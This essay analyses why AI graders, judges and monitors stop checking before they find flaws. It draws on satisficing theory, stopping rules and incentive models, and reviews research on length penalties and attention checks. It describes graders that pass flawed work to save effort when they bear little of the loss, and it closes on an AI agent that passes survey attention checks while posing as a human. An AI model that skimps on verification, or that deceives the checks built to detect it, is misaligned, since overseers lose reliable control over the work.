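# Satisficing by AI graders and overseers that stop verifying too early

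## Satisficing and what it means for an AI grader

Satisficing means stopping a search or a check once the result seems good enough. The idea comes from the study of human decisions, and survey researchers use it to explain careless answers to questionnaires. It is now relevant to AI because language models grade other models' answers, review their code and monitor their actions, and sometimes approve work that contains errors.

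Suppose a model is grading a research report that makes ten factual claims, each with a cited source. Its instructions are to pass the report only if all ten claims hold up. The model opens the first two sources, finds that they support the claims, and passes the report. But claim seven is false, and its source plainly contradicts it. The model had the tools and time to open that source.

If exactly one of the ten claims is false, a grader that checks two at random finds the error one time in five. If three are false, it finds at least one of them a little over half the time (in 24 of the 45 possible pairs). A grader that always checks only the first two claims will never find an error in the other eight, however many times it grades the report.

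### Simon's stopping rule

Economists in the 1950s assumed that a person knows every alternative, can put a value on every outcome and works out which choice is best. In his 1955 article *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon found no evidence that people carry out such computations in choices of any complexity, and he proposed a method that needs less computation. The person sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory instead of ranking them all. Simon called the dividing line the aspiration level, and the person stops searching at the first alternative that reaches it.

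Simon's example is the sale of a house. The owner regards $15,000 as acceptable, offers arrive one at a time, and the owner takes the first that is high enough. A buyer with $25,000 might have called the following week, but the owner stopped looking and will not find out. The aspiration level can also move: it rises when satisfactory alternatives turn up easily and falls when they do not. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, a review of some sixty years of work on the idea, put the procedure into three steps:

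1. Set an aspiration level.
2. Search until the first alternative that meets or exceeds it.
3. If nothing does so within a fixed period, change the level and go back to searching.

An optimizing seller also sets a minimum price and stops when an offer meets it. In an appendix, Simon derived the best minimum for each day, which is the amount the seller can expect to get by waiting if every later minimum is also the best one. Computing it requires the probability distribution of all future offers. The satisficing seller doesn't have this distribution, so they start with a high minimum and adjust it as offers come in, but they can't show that it is the best one.

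Satisficing is not bad in itself. Artinger and colleagues conclude that it typically does worse than optimizing when all the options and probabilities are known, but can do better than complex strategies when nobody can list or compute them. Simon tried satisficing on two chess positions in which a sequence of sixteen moves allowed roughly 10<sup>24</sup> variations, and needed to examine fewer than 100. By the same reasoning, checking two claims out of ten may be a good use of a grader's time when a report recommends restaurants, but a bad one when it recommends drug doses.

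Stopping early is riskier when checking than when choosing, though. The owner who accepts $16,000 has the money, and nothing he learns later will push that offer below his aspiration level. Confirming two claims in a report, however, does not show that the whole report is sound. Simon's chess player stops looking for the best move but still works through the opponent's replies before treating a move as winning. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1953), Simon's earlier draft for the RAND Corporation, adds that such calculations remain incomplete and that the opponent will look for the lines the attacker has analysed wrongly. A grader that stops early applies its aspiration level to the evidence it has gathered, and the report may have a flaw in the part it has not examined.

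If all ten claims must hold for the work to pass, a grader can reject it as soon as it finds one false claim, but must check all ten before passing it. Stopping early under this rule therefore produces false acceptances (passing flawed work), not false rejections.

### Krosnick's account of survey answers

Survey researchers applied the idea of satisficing to a task close to grading, since a respondent who rates a list of items does much the same job as a judge with a scoring sheet. They built on work that divides answering a question into steps. *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) describes four steps in answering a question about attitudes. The respondent interprets the question, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings, uses them to form a judgment, and fits that judgment to an answer.

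Jon Krosnick, who introduced satisficing to survey research with Duane Alwin in 1987, described in 1991 what happens when respondents cut back on these steps. *Satisficing in Surveys*, a 2019 review by Roberts and three colleagues, summarises the theory and covers 141 articles that used it. In weak satisficing, the respondent goes through every step less thoroughly, and typically picks the first acceptable option on the list or agrees with whatever the question asserts. In strong satisficing, the respondent skips one or more steps, and may give every item the same rating, endorse the status quo, answer "don't know" instead of giving an opinion, or choose at random.

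Krosnick also proposed conditions under which this happens, and wrote them as a ratio:

P(satisficing) = a₁ × difficulty ÷ (a₂ × ability × a₃ × motivation)

The letters a₁ to a₃ are weights. Satisficing should rise with the difficulty of the task and fall with the respondent's ability and motivation. Because ability and motivation multiply each other, a loss of one does more damage where the other is already low. Set the weights to one and difficulty to 4 in arbitrary units. A respondent with ability 4 and motivation 4 then scores 0.25, and halving motivation raises this to 0.5. For a respondent with ability 2 the same loss of motivation takes the score from 0.5 to 1. (Nothing in the formula keeps the result below one, so it works better as a statement about which conditions make satisficing more likely than as a literal probability.)

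It is not settled how far the theory holds, even for people. Roberts describes the findings as mixed and notes that researchers mostly infer satisficing from signs of poor answers, using many different indicators. The best-known detection methods include attention checks (items with a known right answer that only an inattentive respondent should miss) and looking for straightlining (the same answer to every item) or speeding (answers faster than careful reading allows). These methods all rely on observable behavior, which makes them attractive for studying machines but also means that each can pick up something other than satisficing.

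The four steps apply fairly easily to the ten-claim report. The grader has to understand the criterion, fetch the evidence for each claim, weigh it and issue a verdict. A grader that opened all ten sources but only skimmed them would be satisficing weakly. The grader in the example satisficed strongly, because it skipped retrieval for eight of the claims. Difficulty and ability have fairly clear counterparts in a model, but motivation does not, so a theory of grader satisficing has to replace it with something else.

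### Judges, agentic judges and monitors

An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to score, compare or approve another model's output. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) expresses the basic case as a function, ŷ = J(x, C). The judge takes the work x and context C, such as a scoring guide or a reference answer, and returns a verdict ŷ. Developers use these verdicts to compare models on benchmarks, to filter machine-written training data, and as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model becomes more likely to produce whatever the judge scores highly. In the last two uses, a false acceptance affects the training of the next model.

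An agentic judge uses tools to gather evidence before giving its verdict, such as by opening files, running code or searching the web. Such judges suit software patches, which may look right but fail when run, and the work of AI agents, whose effects on files and databases may not appear in any transcript. Code review can use either an agentic judge that runs the tests or a judge that only reads the change.

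A monitor reads another agent's actions or reasoning and flags problems. Companies that deploy agents can run a monitor alongside them so that a person or a program can step in before a harmful action takes effect. Unlike a judge, which usually evaluates one finished piece of work, a monitor may have to read a long stream of actions or reasoning, almost all of it harmless.

The definition of an agentic judge by You and colleagues contains Simon's problem almost word for word. At each step t the judge is in a state s<sub>t</sub>, which holds the work and all findings so far. It picks a check a<sub>t</sub>, receives an observation o<sub>t</sub>, and updates the state. At some step T it stops and turns the state into a verdict. The designer can fix T in advance or let the judge choose it.

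Some systems have explicit rules for when to stop. In CollabEval, several models discuss a case, and the system decides whether to continue by checking for consensus and for results that have stopped changing. Evaluation Agent inspects one aspect of the work at a time and stops when the accumulated evidence seems sufficient. These rules are aspiration levels in Simon's sense, but You and colleagues caution that neither agreement nor stability nor apparent sufficiency shows that the judge's confidence is well founded. For example, several copies of a model can agree quickly because all of them skipped the same claim.

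A grader satisfices when it gives a verdict on evidence that seems good enough, although it could have checked further. This does harm when the further checks would have changed the verdict. Both conditions concern behaviour, so they don't require a model to feel effort, boredom or fatigue, and an experimenter can test them by having the same grader carry out the skipped checks. A judge limited by its developer to a one-word answer, with no room to reason, is not satisficing, because the developer chose the stopping point. A judge without tools cannot open a source, but it can still satisfice by reading only half of a long answer carefully or by accepting a calculation it could have redone.

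### Five reasons for a missed error

We can learn little about how a grader worked from a false acceptance alone. The grader that passed the ten-claim report could have gone wrong in at least five ways, which need different fixes.

The grader may have missed the error because it lacked the ability to find it. If claim seven rests on a statistical argument that the model cannot follow, the model could read every line of the source and still see nothing wrong. The remedy in that case is to use a better model or have a person check the claim.

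The evidence a grader needs may never have reached it. You et al. distinguish two forms of this gap. The deciding fact may be the state of an outside system, such as a database that an agent claims to have updated, or it may be knowledge that is in neither the supplied text nor the model's training, such as the current prescribing information for a drug. A grader without tools cannot obtain either kind of evidence.

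Irrelevant cues may have driven the verdict. Graders can respond to the order of options, to length, or to a confident tone. Such a grader may have read claim seven and its source in full and still based its verdict on how polished the prose was.

The grader may have noticed the contradiction and passed the report anyway. Perhaps its threshold for flagging problems was lenient and it treated the contradiction as minor, or perhaps it mentioned the contradiction in its reasoning but left it out of the verdict. More checking would not help in this case, because the grader failed after it had already found the contradiction.

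The fifth possibility is that the grader stopped early. It could have found and understood the evidence, but it gave a verdict without looking. Only this case is satisficing. The five can also occur together. For example, a grader that favors polished prose may stop checking sooner when the prose is polished, so the irrelevant cue affects the verdict by changing when the grader stops.

### Holding the model fixed and raising effort

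If early stopping caused the misses, a grader should separate flawed reports from sound ones better when it does more checking before its verdict. The other explanations mostly don't predict this. A test would change only this verification effort, for example by requiring the grader to open all ten sources or by giving it a higher reasoning setting. The model, reports, sources, tools, and instructions about what counts as a failure would stay the same.

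More effort doesn't help a grader check a source it can't access, and it helps little with an argument that is too difficult for the model. A bias towards polished prose may well persist even when the grader reads for longer. The threshold for flagging a report is more troublesome, because an instruction to "check carefully" can make a grader more suspicious without making it any better informed. It will then flag more reports overall, including more of the flawed ones.

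The grader therefore has to improve at discrimination, which is how well it separates flawed from sound work, whatever its threshold for flagging. The invented counts below show why the number of flags is a poor measure of this. In the example, a grader reviews 100 flawed and 100 sound reports, once at low effort and once at high effort, with two possible results for the high-effort run.

| Run | Flawed reports flagged (of 100) | Sound reports flagged (of 100) | Total flags | Correct verdicts (of 200) | d′ |
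|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low effort | 50 | 16 | 66 | 134 | 1.0 |
| High effort, only the threshold moved | 84 | 50 | 134 | 134 | 1.0 |
| High effort, discrimination improved | 84 | 16 | 100 | 168 | 2.0 |

When only the threshold moves, flags rise from 66 to 134. The grader catches 34 more flawed reports but also flags 34 more sound ones, so the number of correct verdicts does not change. When discrimination improves, the grader catches the same 34 extra flawed reports with no new false alarms. An experimenter who used only flawed reports would see catches rise from 50 to 84 in both cases and could not tell which change had occurred, so this kind of test needs sound reports as well.

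The last column gives d′, a standard measure from signal detection theory, the statistics of yes-or-no decisions made on noisy evidence. The formula is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of flawed reports that the grader flags, F is the share of sound reports that it flags, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Counting correct verdicts leads to the same conclusion here only because the example is symmetrical; in general, that count changes with the grader's threshold for flagging a report. Changing the threshold leaves d′ the same, provided that the grader's suspicion is normally distributed with equal spread for flawed and sound reports. If that assumption looks doubtful, a researcher can collect suspicion scores on a graded scale and compute how often a randomly chosen flawed report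 scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one.

Even a clear rise in discrimination can still be disputed, because ability and effort are hard to separate in a language model. A model that fails at a proof in a hundred words may manage it in ten thousand. A sensible test is whether the grader left room unused. A grader that stopped after a hundred words with ten thousand available stopped early, whereas for one that ran into a limit, someone else set the limit too low. When the higher setting changes nothing, the experiment may not have raised the kind of effort that mattered. For example, the grader may have produced more reasoning but still opened only two sources.

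Researchers studying human choice faced the same difficulty. Artinger and colleagues argue that one cannot tell from outcomes alone whether someone used an aspiration level, and has to observe the search, the stopping rule and the decision. Their review describes the online used-car market, where a conventional equilibrium model fitted the average price and the spread well, but only the aspiration-level model predicted that individual dealers would start high and cut the price at fixed intervals until the car sold. It also describes an experiment in which Caplin, Dean and Martin had participants indicate their preferred option at every moment of the search instead of only at the end. The participants moved from worse to better options one at a time, and stopped when one exceeded their aspiration level.

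The equivalent for a grader is a log of which claims it examined, in what order, and what verdict it would have given after each. Agentic judges routinely record much of this. With the log, a researcher can see whether a verdict improved because the grader examined another claim or because the extra effort changed something else.

Common benchmarks for judges do not supply this evidence. You et al. compared agentic judges with reasoning-only judges on fixed sets of answer pairs and found no consistent advantage for tools. The best agentic judge led on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can spot subtle errors under changes of style, by 83.7 percent to 73.9 percent. It trailed slightly on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs with objectively correct labels, by 66.7 percent to 67.7 percent. The judges use different models with different training, and You et al. point out that such benchmarks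 do not isolate the effect of stopping.

### From survey respondents to AI annotators

In *Old Experience Helps*, Li (2025) explicitly tries to apply survey satisficing to language models that annotate text, sorting documents into categories for social research. Li compares a model labeling a text to a respondent answering a question. Respondents take shortcuts when questions are long or come late in the survey, and Li argues that models similarly fall back on frequent patterns instead of working through the text. Li pairs several survey problems with counterparts in models: order effects with a preference for certain positions or letters, failed attention checks with contradictory answers to rephrased questions, and framing effects with sensitivity to small changes in the prompt.

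The experiment tests a narrower set of claims. Li gave three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 model (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) the abstracts of 816 biomedical papers that experts had already labelled, and asked whether each paper's main contribution was an interesting hypothesis, a technical advance or a new finding. Li then changed the question in three ways: shuffling the answers among the letters A, B and C, rotating the lines while each answer kept its letter, and asking what was *not* the main contribution. A label "flips" if the model's choice changes. Between 10.5 and 25.4 percent of the smallest model's labels flipped, depending on how the question was changed, and the largest model's labels flipped a little above 5 percent of the time on average.

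These flips show that some labels depend on features of the question that shouldn't matter, but they don't establish satisficing in the sense of early stopping. Li restricted every answer to a single token, roughly one word or letter, so the models could not put more effort into checking in one condition than in another. The other explanations all have some support. The shuffling comes close to measuring reliance on irrelevant cues. The negated question offers pairs of categories as answers and is harder, so flips there may reflect limited ability. The models saw only abstracts, while the experts were assessing papers, so the models may have lacked some evidence. Li also gives a cause for order effects that doesn't involve shortcuts. These models process text from left to right, so earlier options affect how they process later ones, but not the reverse.

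Flipping is also only loosely linked to error. For new findings, which made up 79 percent of the set, labels that flipped were less accurate than labels that held. But among the 62 papers that experts had called interesting hypotheses, the flipped labels were often more accurate, in one condition by 55 percentage points. A model that tends to choose the most common label would produce this pattern, because its stable labels would be wrong on the rarer kinds of paper. Whether an answer is stable is therefore not a reliable sign of whether the model was careless.

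Li adds a score for single cases. The model answers yes or no to each category separately, and the score R measures how far the resulting probabilities p<sub>i</sub> lie from an even split among k categories: R = Σ p<sub>i</sub> log(k p<sub>i</sub>). For one abstract, on health-care priorities in Oregon, the smallest model gave probabilities of 0.326, 0.337 and 0.337, which gives a score of zero. By Li's cut-off of 0.36, 45.8 percent of the smallest model's labels were unreliable, compared with 5.0 percent of the largest model's. The score helps decide which labels a person should review, but it measures only how strongly the model favors some categories over others. The grader that passed the ten-claim report after two sources could therefore have scored well.

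## Why a grader might stop checking early

The theory of costly checking replaces the motivation in Krosnick's formula with the resources one more check takes and the share of the loss from a missed flaw that the checker bears.

### A stopping rule for checks

Suppose a piece of work has a flaw with probability p. Each check takes effort c and finds an existing flaw with probability d, independently of the other checks. Checks never raise false alarms. Passing flawed work causes a loss L.

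A flaw escapes k checks with probability (1−d)<sup>k</sup>, so the chance that the work is flawed and still comes through clean is p(1−d)<sup>k</sup>. Sound work always comes through clean, and has probability 1 − p. After k clean checks, the chance that the work is flawed is therefore

q<sub>k</sub> = p(1−d)<sup>k</sup> ÷ [p(1−d)<sup>k</sup> + 1 − p]

One more check finds a flaw with probability q<sub>k</sub>d and saves L if it does. The grader should continue while q<sub>k</sub>dL is greater than c. It only has to look one check ahead, because every clean check lowers q and makes later checks worth less. In *Stopping rules for proofreading*, Ferguson and Hardwick (1989) studied a reader who incurs a penalty for each pass through a manuscript and for each misprint left in it, and showed that this one-step rule is optimal in many important cases.

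The table below uses p = 0.2, d = 0.3 and c = 1.

| Clean checks so far | Chance of a flaw | Value of next check, L = 100 | Value of next check, L = 20 | Flawed work missed if the grader stops here |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 20.0% | 6.0 | 1.2 | 100% |
| 1 | 14.9% | 4.5 | 0.89 | 70% |
| 2 | 10.9% | 3.3 | 0.65 | 49% |
| 3 | 7.9% | 2.4 | 0.47 | 34% |
| 4 | 5.7% | 1.7 | 0.34 | 24% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 1.2 | 0.24 | 17% |
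| 6 | 2.9% | 0.86 | 0.17 | 12% |

A grader that bears the full loss of 100 makes six checks, because a seventh would be worth only 0.86. It misses about 12 percent of flawed work. If it bears only a fifth of the loss, it stops after one check and misses 70 percent.

A grader that bears only part of the losses from flawed work can do better by stopping early, even when this leaves its principal (the person or organization it works for) worse off. Suppose 200 of 1,000 pieces of work are flawed. Six checks let through about 24 of the flawed pieces, and one check lets through 140. If the principal pays for the checks and bears all the losses, its total cost is about 7,700 with six checks and 15,000 with one. If the grader pays for the checks and bears a fifth of the losses, its total cost is about 5,900 with six checks and 3,800 with one.

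The grader stops checking when the chance of a flaw falls below c ÷ dL, which is 3.3 percent when L is the full loss and 16.7 percent when L is a fifth of it. This threshold works like Simon's aspiration level, except that a real grader rarely knows p or d and has to guess the threshold.

### When flaws are rare

If the chance of a flaw is initially below the threshold, the grader doesn't check at all. With a flaw rate of 5 percent and the full loss of 100 for a missed flaw, it makes two checks and misses 49 percent of flawed work. If the flaw rate is 1 percent, it makes no checks and misses all flawed work. The loss from a missed flaw would have to be nearly 2,000 to justify six checks at the 1 percent rate.

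That is reasonable if L really is 100. But it's a problem if a monitor reads thousands of harmless actions for each dangerous one and the dangerous one would do far more damage than the monitor's training reflected.

Blockchain designers know a version of this as the Verifier's Dilemma. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) describes it for a system in which participants earn rewards for useful computation, such as training a model, and verifiers check that they did the work. If the system deters all rational participants from cheating, verifiers gain nothing by checking, so they stop, and cheating becomes profitable again. The paper proves that when verifiers report only "success" or "fail", any fixed set of rewards fails to motivate checking once cheating is rare enough, because the expected reward for catching a cheater no longer covers the cost of checking. *It Takes Two*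 (2024) proposes a remedy based on peer prediction, which pays a verifier according to how its report compares with another verifier's.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that targets appear in well below 1 percent of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

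If an AI grader misses more flaws when flaws are rare, that alone is weak evidence that it stopped checking early. People also miss more targets when targets are rare, and many researchers have explained this by saying that observers give up after inspecting fewer items. But in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues studied displays that people watch continuously, where there is no separate search to quit, and concluded that early quitting did not explain the misses. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker's group reduced misses by mixing in known targets and giving feedback. Eye tracking showed that the observers did not inspect more items, but directed their gaze better towards the features of the planted targets.

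### When checks repeat the same look

The formula assumes that each check has an independent chance of finding the flaw. That is doubtful when a model rereads the same text with the same prompt, since whatever made it miss the flaw the first time may do so again.

Tierney (1983), in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, showed that a proofreader who assumes the same detection rate for every error will underestimate how many remain, because the errors that survive the early readings are mostly the hard ones. Readers catch "hte" more easily than a misspelling in a long German journal title, and most misspellings more easily than a wrong equation number. If readers catch 90 percent of errors on average, a constant rate implies that one error in 10,000 will survive four readings. With one of the spreads in difficulty that Tierney tried, the figure was 22 times higher.

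The same thing can happen in the worked example. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of flaw, and each check has a 0.6 chance of catching the first kind and no chance of catching the second. The average detection rate is still 0.3, but six checks now miss 50 percent of flawed work instead of 12 percent, and the chance of a flaw after six clean checks is 11 percent instead of 2.9 percent. The grader is right to stop repeating the check, but it should try a different one before passing the work, such as running the code instead of rereading it. Tierney suggested sorting errors into categories of similar difficulty and working out when to stop for each.

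A second model may not help if it has the same blind spots as the first. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues from theory, not measurement, that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence for this reason.

### Who bears the loss

The worked example simply assumed that the grader bears a fifth of the loss. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model how such a gap affects a human worker who can do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI system. A worker who delegates also chooses how much effort s to spend verifying the result. The worker's net gain from verification is

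Φ(s) = (1 − p<sub>a</sub>) × [(b + ℓ)p<sub>w</sub> − C<sub>w</sub>] × φ(s) − C<sub>v</sub>(s)

Here p<sub>a</sub> and p<sub>w</sub> are the chances that the AI and the worker get the task right. The worker gains b from success and loses ℓ from failure. The chance of detecting an error is φ(s), and verification costs C<sub>v</sub>(s). This is close to the stopping rule, with 1 − p<sub>a</sub> in place of p and the bracket in place of L, but it adds C<sub>w</sub>, the cost of doing the task by hand. A worker who finds an error has to redo the task, which makes finding it less worthwhile. Something similar may hold for a code reviewer who must reproduce and write up every bug.

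Huang and colleagues assume that each additional check helps less and takes more effort, and that the institution values success relative to effort more than the worker does. Their main result is that behavior changes abruptly. A slightly less reliable verifier may switch from careful checking to manual work, and a slightly slower worker may switch from manual work to delegating without checking.

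With the default values, the AI is right 65 percent of the time and the worker 75 percent. For a worker halfway up the scale of execution efficiency, delegating without checking raises the worker's utility by 1.1 and lowers the institution's by 1.85, compared with having no AI. Without any mistake or bias, this worker starts to verify only when their verification reliability exceeds about 0.18, while the institution would want some verification from anyone above about 0.02.

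Huang and colleagues also fit the model to data from one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician got every finding right in 44.7 percent of cases. With AI help, that fell to 39.5 percent, and the reading took about a third less time. The AI alone got every finding right in 36.8 percent of cases. In the model's terms, the clinician detected about 9 percent of the AI's errors. The example shows how to estimate the model's parameters but does not test the theory.

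One proposed remedy is to reward verification directly when the institution can observe it. Another is to transfer some of the institution's benefit from success to the worker, although a fixed transfer helps with some workers more than others. Improving the AI system does not reliably fix the problem, because it can lead weak verifiers to delegate without checking. Agentic judges leave logs, so the institution can observe their checks, but a reward for opening sources could produce a judge that opens every source without reading any.

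Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study an AI agent that secretly chooses both a language model and a token budget (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). The principal sees only the quality of the result and pays the agent a share α of its value. With x tokens, quality is M(1 − e<sup>−kx</sup>), where M is the model's ceiling and k sets how quickly it gets there. If each token costs c, the agent's best budget is

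x* = (1/k) × ln(αMk/c)

If the agent's share of the value of its work is below τ = c/(Mk), it spends no tokens on reasoning. At higher shares it spends more, and it may switch from a cheap model to a better one. With a single model, the best share for the principal is √τ, at which the agent spends exactly half the tokens it would spend if it kept the full value. The agent therefore stops early even under the principal's best contract of this kind, because getting more effort would require giving the agent more of the value.

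Sreenivas and Larson calibrated the model on pairs of open-weight models answering mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Simple learning algorithms playing the two roles settled close to the predicted contract. But the remedy depends on the principal being able to see how good the work is. This is hard with a grader, since a missed flaw may not be discovered for months, if ever.

A gap in incentives does not always mean too little checking. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms that pay to verify their own AI agents, and finds that when the firms share no common risk, a small coordinated cut in verification would raise welfare. A common risk favors more verification, because verification then also makes losses less likely. The case for expecting too little checking is therefore strongest when a missed flaw hurts people other than those who pay for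 the checks.

### Stopping after the first find

In the models so far, a grader stops because it keeps finding nothing. Radiologists have long worried about the opposite problem, which they call satisfaction of search. After finding one abnormality in an image, a reader becomes more likely to miss another. The original explanation, from the 1960s, was that readers stop looking once the first abnormality explains the image to their satisfaction.

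Stopping after finding one flaw does little harm when a grader only has to pass or reject the work, but it matters when the grader has to list every flaw or judge how serious the flaws are. For example, a code reviewer might report a misnamed variable and stop, and the author might then fix the name and merge a change that still contains a security hole.

Finding one flaw is generally not a good reason to stop checking. Ferguson and Hardwick show that if the number of misprints follows a Poisson distribution (the standard model for independent, scattered events), the best plan is to proofread a fixed number of times, no matter how many misprints turn up. If flaws cluster, as they may in careless work, finding one is a reason to look harder.

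In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested the early-stopping explanation by hiding faint faces in photographs of forests. Sixty participants had an average of 30 seconds per image to find up to two faces. They found 58 percent of the hard faces when these appeared alone, but 48 percent when the same image also contained an easy one. When they missed the hard face, they had searched for 12.8 seconds if they had found an easy face and 16.5 seconds if there was no easy face. People who kept looking for longer after finding an easy face showed a smaller drop in hard faces found. Eighteen radiologists had a similar drop, from 68.5 to 50 percent.

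The link between search time and misses is a correlation across people, so it doesn't prove that longer searches would have removed the effect. Earlier evidence was also mixed. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments in which radiologists spent as long on images with two abnormalities as on images with one, yet still missed more. Adamo and colleagues describe two other explanations: the first find may prime people to look for similar targets, or it may use up attention and working memory. In support of the second, people missed fewer second targets when the experimenters removed the first from the display. The review concludes that no single theory explains all the results.

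So early stopping is only one of several possible causes, even of the effect named after it. An AI reviewer that reports one bug and misses another might have stopped looking after the first, or the first might have led it to look for similar bugs. Telling these apart would require a record of what the reviewer examined after finding the first bug.

### What could act as a cost for a model

Some developers do put a price on thinking during training. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, describes its method in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). In reinforcement learning, each response loses reward in proportion to its length:

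r<sub>len</sub> = −min{C<sub>max</sub>, k(b) × ℓ/L<sub>norm</sub>}

Here ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L<sub>norm</sub> is a reference length and C<sub>max</sub> caps the deduction. The penalty rate k(b) falls exponentially as the requested effort level b rises from 1 to 100. The public service launched in September 2026 offers three effort settings: low (50), high (75) and max (100).

DeepSeek also works out the length this rewards most. If p(ℓ) is the chance of solving a problem after ℓ tokens, that length is where p′(ℓ) = k(b)/L<sub>norm</sub>. The model does best by reasoning until the next token would raise its chance of success by no more than the length penalty for that token. This is the stopping rule from the start of this section. DeepSeek presents the result as an approximation and warns that actual lengths may differ.

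Other developers use similar rewards. The *Athena-Brain Technical Report* (2026), on a model for controlling robots, describes a reward based on a 16,000-token budget. During training, reasoning became shorter while task rewards rose. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes the usual length-penalty reward as combining verifiable accuracy with a penalty for length. This combination does not reward thoroughness itself, although the survey also covers methods that reward individual reasoning steps.

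Shorter reasoning can be more efficient, but developers have also seen it fail. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that a short response may reflect an easy case or a popular guess that ignored the input, and that a simple length penalty doesn't distinguish between them. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a controller that decides when another model should stop reasoning. It warns that penalizing only reasoning that exceeds the budget would lead the controller to stop early on unsolved questions, so the training also penalizes wrong answers that leave much of the budget unused.

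*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) compared a length penalty with a fixed token budget. Under both penalty settings tested, the model learned to produce very short, broken outputs, and accuracy fell to zero. With a fixed budget, the model could use tokens without penalty until they ran out, and training stayed stable. But it had to solve several problems within that budget, so using more tokens on one left fewer for the others.

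Anthropic reports that some models show "context anxiety", meaning they start wrapping up work too soon as they approach what they believe is the limit on how much text they can handle. *Lost in Context*, a study of this behavior, found that models sometimes fail at problems they can solve, partly because they misjudge how many tokens a task will need.

All this is documented, but mostly for models that solve problems or carry out tasks. That it makes models lax graders is a conjecture. There are at least three ways it could happen:

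- **A general habit of brevity.** A model that learned to keep its reasoning short on mathematics problems may do the same when it reviews a proof.
- **Training on mostly sound work.** If 1 percent of the training examples contain flaws, a grader that passes everything is right 99 percent of the time. Perfect checking could add only one percentage point, and even a small price per token might cancel that out. With no price at all, a lucky pass still earns the same reward as a careful one.
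- **Grading in batches.** A model that marks twenty essays in one session has to divide its remaining space among them, so that each check has a cost even if nobody charges for tokens.

### Does a model need to feel the cost?

One objection is that none of this gives a model a reason to save effort. It does not get tired or pay for its own tokens, and nobody deducts reward for length once training is over. Unlike a worker who can go home earlier, it gains nothing by skipping a check.

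*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) offers some support for this view. In 240 runs with two models and 60 tasks, describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). If the models had been weighing effort against reward, one might expect the promise of a reward to matter. A policy that changed the resources the models actually received raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60 to 100 percent, at 4.8 times the cost. However, the experiment was small and did not involve grading.

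A model can stop checking early without calculating whether more checking is worthwhile. Training can leave it with a disposition to stop at the point that used to earn the most reward, and that disposition can persist after the reward is gone. Stopping out of habit counts as satisficing just as much as stopping because of a calculation.

A grader that weighs the effort of checking against the harm a mistake could do would check more when told that a mistake would be serious. A grader that stops out of habit might respond only to cues that mattered in training, such as an effort setting, and stop at the same point whether it was reviewing a restaurant guide or a drug dose.

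## Attention checks and tests with planted errors

Attention checks with known right answers, like those survey researchers use, could show whether an AI grader did the checking its verdict implies.

### Attention checks in surveys

The simplest attention check is an instructed answer. In a list of statements to rate, one line tells the respondent to select "disagree", and anyone who selects something else probably did not read it. Kung (2018) notes that such items have done well at screening out careless respondents. Another kind of check is a question whose answer is obvious to anyone paying attention, such as whether the respondent has ever been to the moon.

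Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009), in *Instructional manipulation checks*, introduced a harder check that looks like an ordinary survey question. Its long block of instructions includes a direction to ignore the question and do something else, such as writing that one has read the instructions. Respondents who go straight to the question fail the check because they give it a sensible answer instead of following that direction. They have cut short the first of the four steps of answering, interpreting the question.

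As many as 46 percent of participants failed the attention check in the original study. Other psychology studies have found careless responding in 3.5 to 16.8 percent of participants, so the rate depends heavily on the check and on who takes it. Oppenheimer and colleagues showed that excluding the people who failed made the data less noisy and increased statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect).

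One objection to attention checks is that they sometimes flag people who were paying attention. In the eye-tracking study *Do instructional manipulation checks measure inattention or miscomprehension*, all 21 respondents passed a short version of the check and six failed a long one. Some of those six put more time and mental effort into it than others, which suggests that they misunderstood the instructions. Others seem to have rushed, and the wrong answers alone would not have distinguished the two groups.

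Excluding people who fail can also bias the sample. If long instructions cause people who read slowly or are answering in a second language to fail, dropping them changes the population the survey describes. The check itself can change the behavior it is supposed to measure. People who have just answered one pay more attention and reason more systematically in later tasks, according to Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues in *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects*.

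### AI agents pass the checks

Attention checks rarely catch an AI system. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent that fills in online surveys while posing as a person. It ran on OpenAI's o4-mini with a general prompt of about 500 words. Westwood gave it 20 different checks, 300 times each, and it made 10 mistakes in 6,000 trials. It also never claimed to have visited the moon or to have been elected president.

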